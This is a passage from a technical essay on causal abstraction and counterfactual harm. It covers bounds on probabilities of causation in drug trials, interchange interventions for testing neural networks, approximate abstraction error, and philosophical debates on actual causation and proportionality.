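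Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to Mueller and Pearl, that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. This seems right for λ = 0, since benefit minus harm is then the difference in survival. But it concerns decisions made before treatment. After a patient has died on treatment 2, her family may ask whether she would have lived without it. In the model of Richens and colleagues, half of such patients would have. The treatment's average effect, a 30-point gain in survival, does not answer the family's question.

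How much an abstraction must preserve depends on which of the two concepts of harm is used. For interventionist harm, interventional consistency is enough if utility depends only on the high-level state. The model that merges both treatments into "treated" is then adequate, because each treatment raises survival by the same amount.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add a newer objection, that minimising counterfactual harm can lead in a circle. Their invented example has three options for latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

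| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which are worse for most patients than no treatment. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so they rank equally under interventionist harm.

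This objection applies to counting how many people are worse off, but not to the measure of Richens and colleagues, which also counts by how much. Suppose a doctor takes the current treatment as the default and switches only if the new one has a higher expected utility after subtracting λ times its harm. Harm is never negative, so if λ is not negative either, every switch raises expected utility. A series of switches therefore cannot lead back to the first treatment.

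The circle also disappears if the model records only whether the patient survives the year. Nobody dies on either antibiotic, so neither harms anyone in this model. In the detailed model, strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would have, but the simpler model records all of these patients as "alive".

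## Checking an abstraction against evidence

Checking whether an abstraction gets counterfactuals right is very different for a hospital than for an engineer with a simulator or a neural network. The hospital has records and trial results but no complete causal model of its patients, while the engineer has a low-level model that she can run as often as she likes.

### What two survival rates reveal

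Suppose a trial shows that a proportion a of patients survive without a drug and a proportion b survive with it. Let q be the proportion who would live untreated and die treated. The two rates and q together determine how common each kind of patient is:

| Without the drug | With the drug | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | a − q |
| lives | dies | q |
| dies | lives | b − a + q |
| dies | dies | 1 − b − q |

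None of these can be negative, so

max(0, a − b) ≤ q ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, derived sharp bounds on quantities like q, the narrowest that follow from the data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that these bounds assume nothing about the causal structure except that it fits the data.

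If both rates are 0.5, as in the drug and genotype example, q can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so even an unlimited trial of the drug cannot distinguish Y = U from Y = X XOR U. In general, the range is as wide as the smallest of a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b, so it is narrow only if survival or death is rare in one of the groups. For the two treatments that each raise survival from 50% to 80%, the range is 0 to 20%. The true share of patients killed who would otherwise have lived is 0 for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, and both figures are within this range.

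Records of what happened when nobody assigned the treatment can narrow the range. In the hypertension example, 40% of patients would survive without the drug and 25% with it. A trial alone puts q between 15% and 40%. The hospital's records add these figures:

| | Lived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| Did not take it | 22.7% | 48.3% |

If 25% of patients would live with the drug, and 21.5% took it and lived, then only 3.5% went without it and would have lived with it. Since 22.7% went without it and lived, at least 22.7 − 3.5 = 19.2% lived untreated and would have died on the drug. Anyone who would live untreated and die treated must be either an untreated survivor (22.7%) or a treated patient who died (7.5%), so the upper limit is 22.7 + 7.5 = 30.2%. The true figure is 22.5%. *Causality in the Can* (2024), a study of Diet Coke and body fat, gives the general formula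 for combining the two kinds of data in this way.

The same reasoning helps with narrower questions. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, at most 3.5/48.3, or about 7%, would have lived with it. The full model gives 2%.

The records help here because physicians prescribed according to what they knew about their patients. But in the drug and genotype example, the dose is independent of the genotype, so the records give the same information as the trial and the range stays at 0 to 1/2. Measuring the genotype would determine q, because q is 0 among patients with G = 0 and 1 among those with G = 1, so it is 1/2 overall. *Causality in the Can* gives bounds that use any measured variables that the treatment does not affect. A modeller who drops the genotype before anyone collects the data loses the measurement that would show which high-level equation is correct.

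Researchers can also narrow the range by making an assumption. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, point out that experiments cannot determine the joint probability of the two outcomes without an extra assumption, such as monotonicity, which here would mean that the drug kills nobody who would have lived without it (q = 0). *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) calls this the "no harm" assumption. It cannot be used to measure harm, because it assumes there is none. A trial refutes it if a is greater than b, but can confirm it only if nobody survives without the drug or everybody survives with it.

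### Whether data can justify a grouping

Merging 5 mg and 10 mg into "took the drug" gives correct counterfactuals only if both doses would have the same result in each patient. A trial that finds different survival rates for the two doses shows that some patients would have different results. But if half the patients survive on each dose, the proportion who would live on one and die on the other can be anything from 0 to 100%. Equal rates prove that the doses are interchangeable only when everybody survives or everybody dies.

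Xia and Bareinboim similarly conclude that, without information about the low-level equations, the only grouping guaranteed to meet their abstract invariance condition is one that merges no values. In their restaurant study, a meal with 20 grams of protein has the same calories as one with 20 grams of carbohydrate, but if only protein affects body mass, merging the two meals violates the condition.

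### Identification through an abstraction

A quantity is identifiable if the data and a causal diagram determine its value. Xia and Bareinboim extend this idea to two levels, assuming the grouping is sound. A low-level question is identifiable through an abstraction if any low-level model and high-level model that both fit the cluster diagram and match on the data also give the same answer. They prove that this holds exactly when the high-level version of the question is identifiable in the ordinary sense. Someone with a sound grouping can therefore translate the data with τ and use standard methods on the high-level variables.

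Their cancer drug example shows how the answer depends on which variables the modeller drops. If the high-level model leaves out wealth, its diagram must allow for an unobserved common cause of treatment and recovery. One model that fits the diagram and the observed frequencies then implies that 95% of patients would recover if everyone had to take both doses, while another implies 29%. If the high-level model keeps wealth, the recovery rate is identifiable from the observed frequencies. Among patients who took both doses, 90% of the wealthy and 10% of the others recovered. Half of all patients are wealthy, so the true rate is 50%.

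To test whether a question is identifiable, Xia and Bareinboim train two neural networks on the translated data, both built to respect the cluster diagram. They push one towards the lowest answer that still fits the data and the other towards the highest. If the two answers are equal, the procedure returns that answer. Otherwise, it reports failure. For the drug and genotype example, ideal training would end at q = 0 and q = 1/2.

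Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, had developed this search for models at a single level. They tested it in 32 settings, using four questions and four diagrams, with and without experimental data. One version used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot distinguish from real data. This version was more accurate on average at determining identifiability than a version based on maximum likelihood. The maximum-likelihood version did badly on the unidentifiable questions and may be biased towards classifying every question as identifiable. That bias would be dangerous in judgments of harm, because the user would get a single figure when the data are consistent with many. The four questions included the effect of a treatment on the people who took it, but not the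 joint probability q.

Xia and Bareinboim ran one counterfactual experiment across levels, using images of coloured handwritten digits. In their data, most 0s are red and most 5s are cyan. They asked what images of a 5 would have looked like if the digit had been 0. The correct answer is mostly cyan 0s. A network that ignored causation produced ordinary 0s instead. A causal network that worked directly on the pixels produced some digits that still resembled 5s, and one that worked on a learned high-level representation came closest to the correct images. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they judged the results from samples of images. They also trained the representation so that another network could reconstruct the original image from it, so the experiment hardly tests whether an abstraction that merges states preserves counterfactuals.

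### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

A causal diagram can rule out counterfactuals that are consistent with the results of every intervention. Xia and colleagues describe a casino with three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A data scientist suspects that the casino predicts which machine each customer will choose and gives that machine an average payout, one of the others a good payout and the third a bad one. In her model, customers win 40% of the time, whether they choose a machine or someone assigns them one. But those who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. Her model is incompatible with a diagram in which the choice affects winning and the two have no common cause, because that diagram implies that customers' choices carry no information about how they would do on another machine.

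An experimenter could check this by asking each customer which machine she is about to play and then sending her to a random one. The results for customers who chose machine 2 but were sent to machine 0 are a direct sample of what would have happened if people who chose machine 2 had played machine 0. The only condition is that asking must not change the choice.

Arvind Raghavan and Elias Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025) works out which counterfactual quantities an experimenter can sample in this way. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the available physical operations must produce samples that preserve how one individual's outcomes are related. The main obstacle is a quantity that requires two versions of the same variable for the same individual, either directly or through its causes. For example, if two reviewers independently read the same job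 application, an experimenter can put a man's name on one copy and a woman's name on the other and observe both decisions, but cannot observe what a single reviewer would decide under each name, because reading the application once changes the reviewer.

No trial can measure the proportion q, because it depends on each patient's survival both with and without the drug. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* classes a joint probability of this kind as something one can assume but not measure. For a reversible condition such as a headache, one could try the drug one week and nothing the next, but this reveals both outcomes for the same context only if nothing else that matters has changed in between.

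### Replaying a case

If the low-level model is a program, a researcher can run it twice with the same inputs, starting state and random numbers, and alter only one variable in the second run. Both runs then have the same context. In a simulation of the drug and genotype example, one run without the drug and one with 5 mg give both outcomes for the same patient, and a single patient is enough to refute Y = U. More generally, checking a high-level model means looking for a high-level context that reproduces a case's outcomes under all the matched interventions.

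Keeping the random numbers the same takes some care. Suppose a simulator draws a random number for side effects only when a patient takes the drug. If the patient takes the drug in one run but not the other, every later draw shifts by one place, and the runs no longer describe the same case. The programmer can prevent this by assigning each background variable its own random number in advance.

Replays also show only the program's counterfactuals, which may differ from those of the patients it simulates. A programmer who knows only the two survival rates could write either Y = U or Y = X XOR U into the simulator, and the replays would match whichever she chose. This is not a problem when the program itself is the object of study, as with a neural network or the software in a vehicle.

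There are usually too many possible replays to run them all, so the result is an estimate. If 300 randomly chosen cases show no mismatch between the models, we can be 95% confident that the models would disagree in fewer than 1% of all cases.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers use replays to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory behind a common test, the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the high-level model claims that it first adds two of them and then adds the third. The test has four steps:

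1. Run the network on a base input, such as 2, 3 and 4.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 1, 7 and 5, and record the values of the internal units that are supposed to hold the first sum.
3. Run the base input again with those units set to the recorded values.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model, which gives 8 + 4 = 12, and check whether the network's answer is also 12.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two models agree. If the network has no randomness, its base input serves as the context, so the test compares the models case by case. This comparison gives much stronger evidence about counterfactuals than a comparison of average outcomes. However, it covers only the units that the analyst swaps and only the internal values that some source input produces.

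Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gave an early account of how overdetermination misleads tests based on counterfactuals. Suppose either of two units is enough to make a network label a picture "dog", and both are active. Replacing either unit's value alone with its value for a picture of a cat doesn't change the label, so an analyst who swaps one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. For such pictures, a high-level model in which the label depends on neither unit would score 100% on these single swaps, but swapping both units together refutes it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* makes the same point about causal models in general, and criticises an earlier measure of distance between models for considering interventions on only one variable at a time.

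A backup unit that becomes active only when the first unit is switched off needs a different test. The analyst can hold the backup at its actual, inactive value while swapping the first unit, just as the Halpern–Pearl definitions hold Billy's miss fixed to show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. This test requires separate access to the backup, and a high-level model that omits the backup can still have perfect accuracy on every swap that its variables can represent. Perfect accuracy is therefore evidence for the counterfactuals tested, but not for every verdict about actual causes.

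### How far apart two models are

Few abstractions of real systems are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives the example of El Niño. The low-level model has variables for wind speeds and sea temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific, while the high-level model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. To measure the error, one chooses a distance between high-level states and compares the state reached through the low-level model with the one reached through the high-level model. For models without probabilities, the error is the largest such distance over all contexts and permitted interventions, using the context map that makes this largest distance as small as possible.

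For probabilistic models, the paper averages the distance over contexts for each intervention and takes the largest average as the error. The context map must also carry the low-level distribution to the high-level one. If the distance between two states is 0 when they are the same and 1 otherwise, the error is the proportion of cases in which the high-level model gets the result wrong under the worst intervention.

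The paper states that this error is 0 if and only if the high-level model is an exact abstraction. But its definition of an exact probabilistic abstraction only requires agreement about interventions, so Y = U in the drug and genotype example is a counterexample. Any value of U we assign to a patient is wrong either with the drug or without it. Every context map is therefore wrong for at least half of all patients under one of the two interventions, so the error is at least 1/2 even though the model counts as exact.

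If no treatment is the default, giving everyone the drug would harm half of all patients in the low-level model and none under Y = U. Expected harm can therefore differ by 1/2 even when interventional error is zero. This is the largest gap possible in this setting, because the range for q is never wider than 1/2.

An error measured case by case gives a much better guarantee. Suppose the high-level distribution comes from a context map that is wrong in at most a proportion e of cases under treatment, and at most e without it. The two models can disagree about whether a patient would be harmed only if they disagree about at least one of her two outcomes. This happens in at most e + e of cases, so

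gap in expected harm ≤ 2e.

This bound is derived here and does not come from the paper. It cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, suppose the drug makes no difference to any of 100 patients. The high-level model wrongly implies that one patient, who would live either way, would die on the drug, and that another, who would die either way, would live without it. The model makes one error under each intervention, so e is 1%, but it implies that the drug harms 2% of patients.

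The bound also extends to degrees of wellbeing. If the high-level utilities are off by at most α on average under each of the two acts, the harm measure of Richens and colleagues is off by at most 2α on average, because the error in a difference is at most the sum of the errors in its two terms.

Averaging over the realisations of an intervention weakens the guarantee. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* lets the modeller weight low-level interventions by how likely they are. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F is unlikely to do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. This weighting is sensible for prediction, but suppose that 5 mg and 10 mg of a drug save opposite halves of the patients, as in an earlier example, and that only 1% of treated patients get 10 mg. A high-level model that represents every treated patient as having taken 5 mg is wrong about only 1% of them,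 but that 1% is everyone who took 10 mg.

### Why one verdict has no such guarantee

A bound on the average does not show which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 treated patients die, and that all 10 would have lived without the drug. A high-level model gets every other patient right but implies that these 10 would have died anyway. It makes no errors under treatment and errs in 1% of cases without it. It puts expected harm at 0 instead of 1%, an error well within the bound, even though it gives the wrong verdict on all 10 deaths.

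People usually ask about harm after something has gone wrong, so the cases they ask about are not a random sample. If these cases make up a proportion p of the total, all the errors could fall among them, and the bound on the average gap within that group rises from 2e to 2e/p. In the example, e and p are both 1%, so the bound is 2, which doesn't rule out any possible gap.

A limit on the error in every case, rather than on average, supports some individual verdicts. Suppose the high-level utility is never off by more than α. Then an act harmed someone if the model implies that it lowered her utility by more than 2α, and did not harm her if the model implies that it raised her utility by more than 2α. Between those limits, even a tiny error can change "harmed" to "not harmed". When the only outcomes are life and death, the model is either right or completely wrong in each case.

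Thresholds cause the same trouble when the low-level model is an approximation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* shows that applying an exact abstraction to a slightly wrong low-level model can multiply the error by up to the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between two states. In an election that ends 50 to 49, a mistake about one vote can reverse the result.

Errors have more chances to affect judgments about actual causes, because testing for a cause may require checking the model under many interventions, one for each combination of witness and alternative value. If the test uses m interventions and the model is wrong about each in at most a proportion e of cases, the chance that it is wrong about at least one in a randomly chosen case can be as high as m × e. If ten other variables could be part of the witness, showing that an event was not a cause requires ruling out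 1,024 witnesses. With an error rate of 0.1% for each intervention, this bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, even before allowing for witnesses that the high-level model lacks.

Someone who can run the low-level model and has stored the context does not need to rely on an average. Two runs are enough to show how a particular person would have fared under the default, and further runs can test particular witnesses. For the patient who has already died, the evidence may leave several answers open, and a high-level model that gives only one of them leaves out that uncertainty.

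## Which level's verdict counts when the two differ

When a simpler model changes a causal verdict, the simplification is at fault only if the detailed model's verdict was right. Most people would say that verdict was right about Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle, but wrong about the railway switch, which affected only the train's route. Leaving out the intermediate variables makes the verdict about Suzy wrong and corrects the one about the switch, so we can't always trust either the detailed model or the simpler one.

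Some philosophers treat causation as relative to a model and ask which models are suitable. Gallow looks for a theory that gives the same verdict in every accurate model. Others hold that the cause should be as coarse or as fine as the effect.

### Choosing a suitable model

Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in another. They think that nature does not determine a single correct set of variables, but that we can still criticise a model whose predictions are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete. They fault the coarse bottle model because it cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks hitting at once. To show that one event preempted another, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. In a murder trial with two gunmen, that variable might be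 the side on which the bullet entered.

This advice works for the bottle example but not for the railway example. A modeller who follows it will include both tracks, because they show which route the train took, and the switch will then count as a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock also noticed that adding the hits creates a new path from Suzy's throw to the bottle, because her hit prevents Billy's. They suggested that extra variables change a verdict only when they add a path. For example, inserting a small brush fire between the match and the forest fire would make no difference. The railway is a counterexample. A model with only the right-hand track has two paths from the switch to the arrival, one through that track and one direct. Inserting the left-hand track into the direct path adds no new path, but it makes the switch a cause under all the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

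In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) examined five published examples in which the updated definition seemed to give the wrong answer. For each, he found a second story that fits the same simple model but people judge differently, so the model must leave out something that affects their judgments. He repaired the model in four of the five by adding variables. The same approach works for the bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. If we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, the antidote is no longer a cause of the victim's survival, and we do not need to rank worlds by normality.

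### A verdict that keeps changing

These repairs turn causes into non-causes. Halpern asked whether adding more variables could turn them back into causes, and proved that under the updated definition the verdict can keep alternating forever as variables are added. The bodyguard example illustrates the first few changes. Let A = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and B = 1 if the victim survives, and suppose both happen.

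1. In the first model, A does not affect B, so the antidote is not a cause.
2. Add a variable X, which is 1 if the coffee contains no poison. The victim now dies if X = 0 and A = 0. Because X is actually 1, all predictions about A and B stay the same. But the updated definition lets us suppose that X = 0, and survival then depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause.
3. Add a variable Y that copies X, and let the victim also die if A = 1 and X differs from Y. If we suppose that X = 0 and return Y to its actual value of 1, the victim dies even with the antidote. This violates the definition's safeguard, so the antidote is not a cause.

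Adding another variable like X makes the antidote a cause again, and then adding another like Y reverses that. Each new model gives the same results as the previous one, in every context, for all interventions on the variables they share.

Halpern calls this result disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it. He argues that most further details matter only in very abnormal circumstances, because otherwise we would probably have noticed them sooner.

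Halpern makes this precise by assuming that a world is not at least as normal as the actual one if a newly added variable has a value that its equation would not give it. The world with poisoned coffee then cannot serve as a witness, because X would be 0 when its equation gives 1. He proves that under this assumption, adding variables never turns a single event that is not a cause into a cause, so the verdict can change only once, from "cause" to "not a cause".

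A verdict about several events taken together can change one more time. In Halpern's example, two optical scanners record a vote. At first, one scanner's reading is by itself a cause of the candidate's victory, so the two readings together are not minimal and therefore not a cause. They become a cause when he adds one variable, and stop being one when he adds another. He also proves that, under the assumption, a verdict cannot go from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

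Halpern admits that the assumption is strong. His ranking of worlds ignores the background variables, so the assumption means that the value the new variable took in this case was its normal one. That is reasonable when the variable represents an assassin who never turned up, but less so when it took an unusual value.

Under the modified definition, by contrast, a single event that is a cause stays one when we add variables. If we also adopt Halpern's normality assumption, an event that is not a cause can't become one either. (His paper does not discuss this, but his proof is easy to adapt.) The verdict on a single event is then the same in every extension of the first model, even if that model was a poor one. The switch correctly stays a non-cause, but Suzy's throw wrongly stays one too if we start from the coarse bottle model, because in its witness Billy's rock misses when the equation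 implies a hit. The updated definition handles both cases correctly under the same assumption, since it can use a world in which neither child throws.

Suppose a school has a rule that whoever breaks a bottle must pay for it, and the teachers who wrote it thought only about who throws. They then learn that one rock can arrive before another. If causation is relative to a model, no model-independent fact settles who must pay. The teachers have to decide which model better suits the purpose of their rule. The richer model probably does, because it distinguishes a child whose rock broke the bottle from one whose rock did not. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that modelers can stop adding detail when the verdict stays the same in every further extension, which is a strong reason to accept the current model. If the verdict keeps alternating, a lawyer could object to whichever model the other side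 chose.

### One verdict in every accurate model

A philosopher who thinks there is a fact about who broke the bottle, whatever model we use, must decide what to conclude when accurate models give different results. Gallow considers two simple rules. The first counts an event as a cause if at least one accurate model makes it a cause, so showing that something was not a cause requires checking every accurate model. The second counts an event as a cause only if every accurate model makes it one, so showing that something was a cause requires the same check.

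Under the modified definition, neither rule gives the usual answers for both examples. Under the first rule, the switch is a cause because it is one in the model with both tracks. Under the second rule, Suzy's throw is not a cause unless we reject the coarse bottle model as inaccurate.

Gallow proposes what he calls a model-invariant theory, which gives the same verdict in every accurate model, so one model is enough. Besides his rule for dropping explained variables, he has one for background factors. We may leave out a background factor and put its actual value into the equations if every remaining equation can still produce each value of its variable. For example, a model of lighting a match need not mention oxygen as long as there is oxygen in the room. But we cannot leave out something that is actually preventing the match from lighting, because the remaining equation would imply that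 the match never lights.

These rules cause trouble for any theory that relies on a witness. In Gallow's version of the bottle example, the rules let us treat Billy's throw as background, so that his rock hits exactly when Suzy does not throw. They then let us drop his hit from the model, which removes the witness for Suzy's throw.

Gallow uses *local dependence* instead. An outcome locally depends on an input to its equation if changing that input, while holding the equation's other inputs at their actual values, changes the outcome. The bottle shatters if Suzy's rock or Billy's rock hits it, and only Suzy's does. If her hit is changed to a miss and Billy's is still a miss, the bottle survives, so the shattering locally depends on her hit. Her hit also locally depends on her throw, and Gallow links the two dependences into a chain. The chain counts as causation only if the contrasts match,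 which they don't in the example of the dog bite and the taxi.

Matching contrasts are not enough because, as with the switch and the trainee assassin, the equations alone cannot separate causes from non-causes. Gallow borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. If we leave other threats in the background, its equations match those for the switch and for Suzy with Billy's throw in the background:

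| Event | What it brings about | What it prevents | Outcome | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | Her rock hits | Billy's rock hits | The bottle shatters | A cause |
| The engineer flips the switch | The train takes the right-hand track | The train takes the left-hand track | The train arrives | Not a cause |
| The boulder falls | The hiker jumps | The path stays clear | The hiker survives | Not a cause |

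In each case the outcome happens if either of the two middle events does. To tell the cases apart, Gallow adds information about which values are defaults, meaning states that things stay in unless something acts on them. A bottle stays whole by default, and Suzy's throw, her hit and the shattering all depart from the default. A hiker stays alive by default. In the published version of the theory, Gallow suggests that a cause transmits its departure from the default to its effect.

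In Gallow's theory, an unbroken chain of departures is sufficient for causation but not necessary. If it were necessary, removing a variable from the middle of a chain could change the verdict.

Gallow says that a theory like his, which relies on defaults, is incomplete without an independent account of what makes a value a default, and he leaves that account to others. Defaults may also depend on what we take for granted. For example, death is a departure from the default for a healthy person, but arguably not for someone who has eaten poisoned food. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, notes that philosophers who think causation is an objective feature of the world have reason to resist adding norms to it, and looks instead for a stricter standard for which models we may use. Gallow's later work still relies on defaults.

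The guarantee also applies only to models that Gallow counts as accurate, and only when variables are removed. It excludes the coarse bottle model, which he rejects. His rules do not cover merging the two hits into one variable, or two doses into one. Gallow also assumes from the start that a switch is not a cause, so his theory cannot be independent evidence for that judgment. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory, still describe Gallow's as their strongest competitor.

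On Gallow's view, if the teachers charged both children because the coarse model treats them alike, they made a factual mistake. They can correct it by learning which rock arrived first, without rethinking the rule. Details that Gallow's rules let them drop, such as where Suzy's rock was halfway to the bottle, could never have mattered. But the teachers need a default for every variable they add, and people may disagree about the defaults for much the same reasons they disagree about blame.

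### A cause that fits the effect

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a crimson object and pecks. It seems natural to say the pigeon pecked because the object was red, not because it was crimson, since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to account for the effect but no more specific.

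*Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives an everyday example in which a 32-pound picture falls off its hook. On Yablo's principle, it fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, not because it weighed 32 pounds.

Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that a high-level cause often excludes its low-level realisation from being a cause. They think of a cause as something that makes the difference between the effect happening and not happening. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one. If the object had not been red, the pigeon would not have pecked, but if it had not been crimson, it might have been another shade of red and the pigeon would still have pecked. James Woodward takes the more moderate view that the low-level factor is still a cause, but the high-level one can give a better explanation.

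If we apply the difference-making test directly to the bottle, neither child's throw makes the difference, because the other child also threw. The event that makes the difference is "at least one of them threw". We can build a high-level model with one variable for this event and one for the bottle. The model is correct about every counterfactual it can express, but we can't use it to decide who must pay.

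Proportionality works better as a way to choose how to describe a cause that another theory has already identified. The other theory would decide between Suzy and Billy, and proportionality would then favour "Suzy threw a rock" over a description that includes the rock's exact weight. In the switch case, the answer depends on which effect we are explaining. The switch determines whether the train arrives by the right-hand track, but makes no difference to whether it arrives.

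Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's principle, as he states it, gives no reason to prefer a coarser variable, because almost anything with at least two values can count as a variable. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have been safe at any speed up to 30. One variable has the values "over 30" and "not over 30". Another has only the values "exactly 50" and "exactly 20". Both fit the effect perfectly, since the first value of each goes with the crash and the second with safety.

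One could also require the values to cover every possibility, which would exclude the variable with only two speeds. Franklin-Hall argues that this overcorrects by favouring causes so general that they are almost empty, such as "conditions sufficient for a crash were present". She argues that adding a preference for relationships that hold across many circumstances does not solve the problem.

An abstraction avoids the first half of this objection because the map τ has to give every low-level state a high-level value, and a variable with only two possible speeds has no value for a car travelling at 40 mph. The second half still applies, because the model in which "at least one of them threw" is the cause is a legitimate abstraction but too general. Excluding it requires deciding beforehand that the two throws belong in separate clusters.

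*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) notes that proportionality has proved hard to define clearly and consistently. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* asks whether it is ever right to choose variables that lose a little causal information, as lossy image compression loses some detail.

Proportionality is the most reassuring of these positions for someone who states what they care about in coarse terms. It implies that new detail matters only if it divides a value of a high-level variable into parts with different effects on something they care about. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a man who comes home to a stuck front door and a sensitive burglar alarm. Any push sets off the alarm, but only a hard push opens the door. A rule against setting off the alarm can refer to pushing, even after we learn that pushes differ in force.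 A rule against opening the door has to distinguish hard pushes from gentle ones, and anyone who cares about both effects needs a variable with three values.

### Whether people prefer coarse or fine causes

These theories rely heavily on intuition. So does an opposing argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who held that if a high-level property can have several physical realisations, the physical properties do all the causing. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, 2022) tested whether non-philosophers agree with him, using participants in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

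Participants imagined they were scientists studying a plant called a yorgi, which gives lizards small tears in their arteries. Some read that all yorgis are made of the same molecules. Others read that yorgis come in two kinds, whose molecules damage arteries in different ways. A lizard then ate a yorgi of a known kind and fell ill. Some participants saw a similar story about rocks.

In the first experiment, 68 people chose whether the plant caused the illness because it was a yorgi or because of its molecules. When all yorgis had the same molecules, most people chose the molecules. When there were two molecular kinds of yorgi, people showed no clear preference. Kim's view predicts the opposite shift, towards the molecules, because he denies that a property with several realisations is a cause.

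The second experiment had 322 participants, who could say that both explanations were true. The third had 218, and in the version with two kinds of yorgi, each kind also produced its own form of the illness. Participants said what had caused the illness and what had caused the particular damage to the arteries. The table covers the roughly two thirds of participants who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules (or the equivalent for rocks). The ranges reflect three wordings of the question, which asked what made the difference, what caused the effect or what physically produced it.

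| Effect | Realisations of the cause | Both are causes | Only the low-level property | Only the high-level property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level, second experiment | One | 74–88% | 9–21% | 0–5% |
| High-level, second experiment | Two | 55–77% | 10–23% | 10–23% |
| High-level, third experiment | One | 71–88% | 6–24% | 0–6% |
| High-level, third experiment | Two | 52–65% | 16–30% | 6–20% |
| Low-level, third experiment | One | 81–90% | 10–19% | 0% |
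| Low-level, third experiment | Two | 24–35% | 64–71% | 0–8% |

When the effect was the illness, most people accepted causes at both levels. This counts against Kim's claim that his view is intuitive. It also counts against List and Menzies, although the share who chose only the high-level cause rose when there were two realisations. When the effect was the particular damage and the cause had two realisations, most people chose only the molecules. Proportionality would predict this, because being a yorgi does not determine which kind of damage occurs.

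Blanchard and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggested simpler tendencies. In one from 2014, people expected a cause to be at the same level as its effect. In the other, from 2016, non-experts preferred explanations from a more basic science. Neither tendency accounts for the whole pattern.

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. The participants were a narrow group, each property had at most two realisations, and the stories described every mechanism in detail. People might judge differently if a high-level cause had millions of realisations, as a bloc's vote total does.

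The experiments also did not include preemption. Someone can consistently say that the lizard fell ill both because it ate a yorgi and because of the molecules, since these describe the same meal. But the two bottle models differ on whether Billy's throw was part of the cause. The teachers cannot accept both answers, because they have to decide whether Billy pays.
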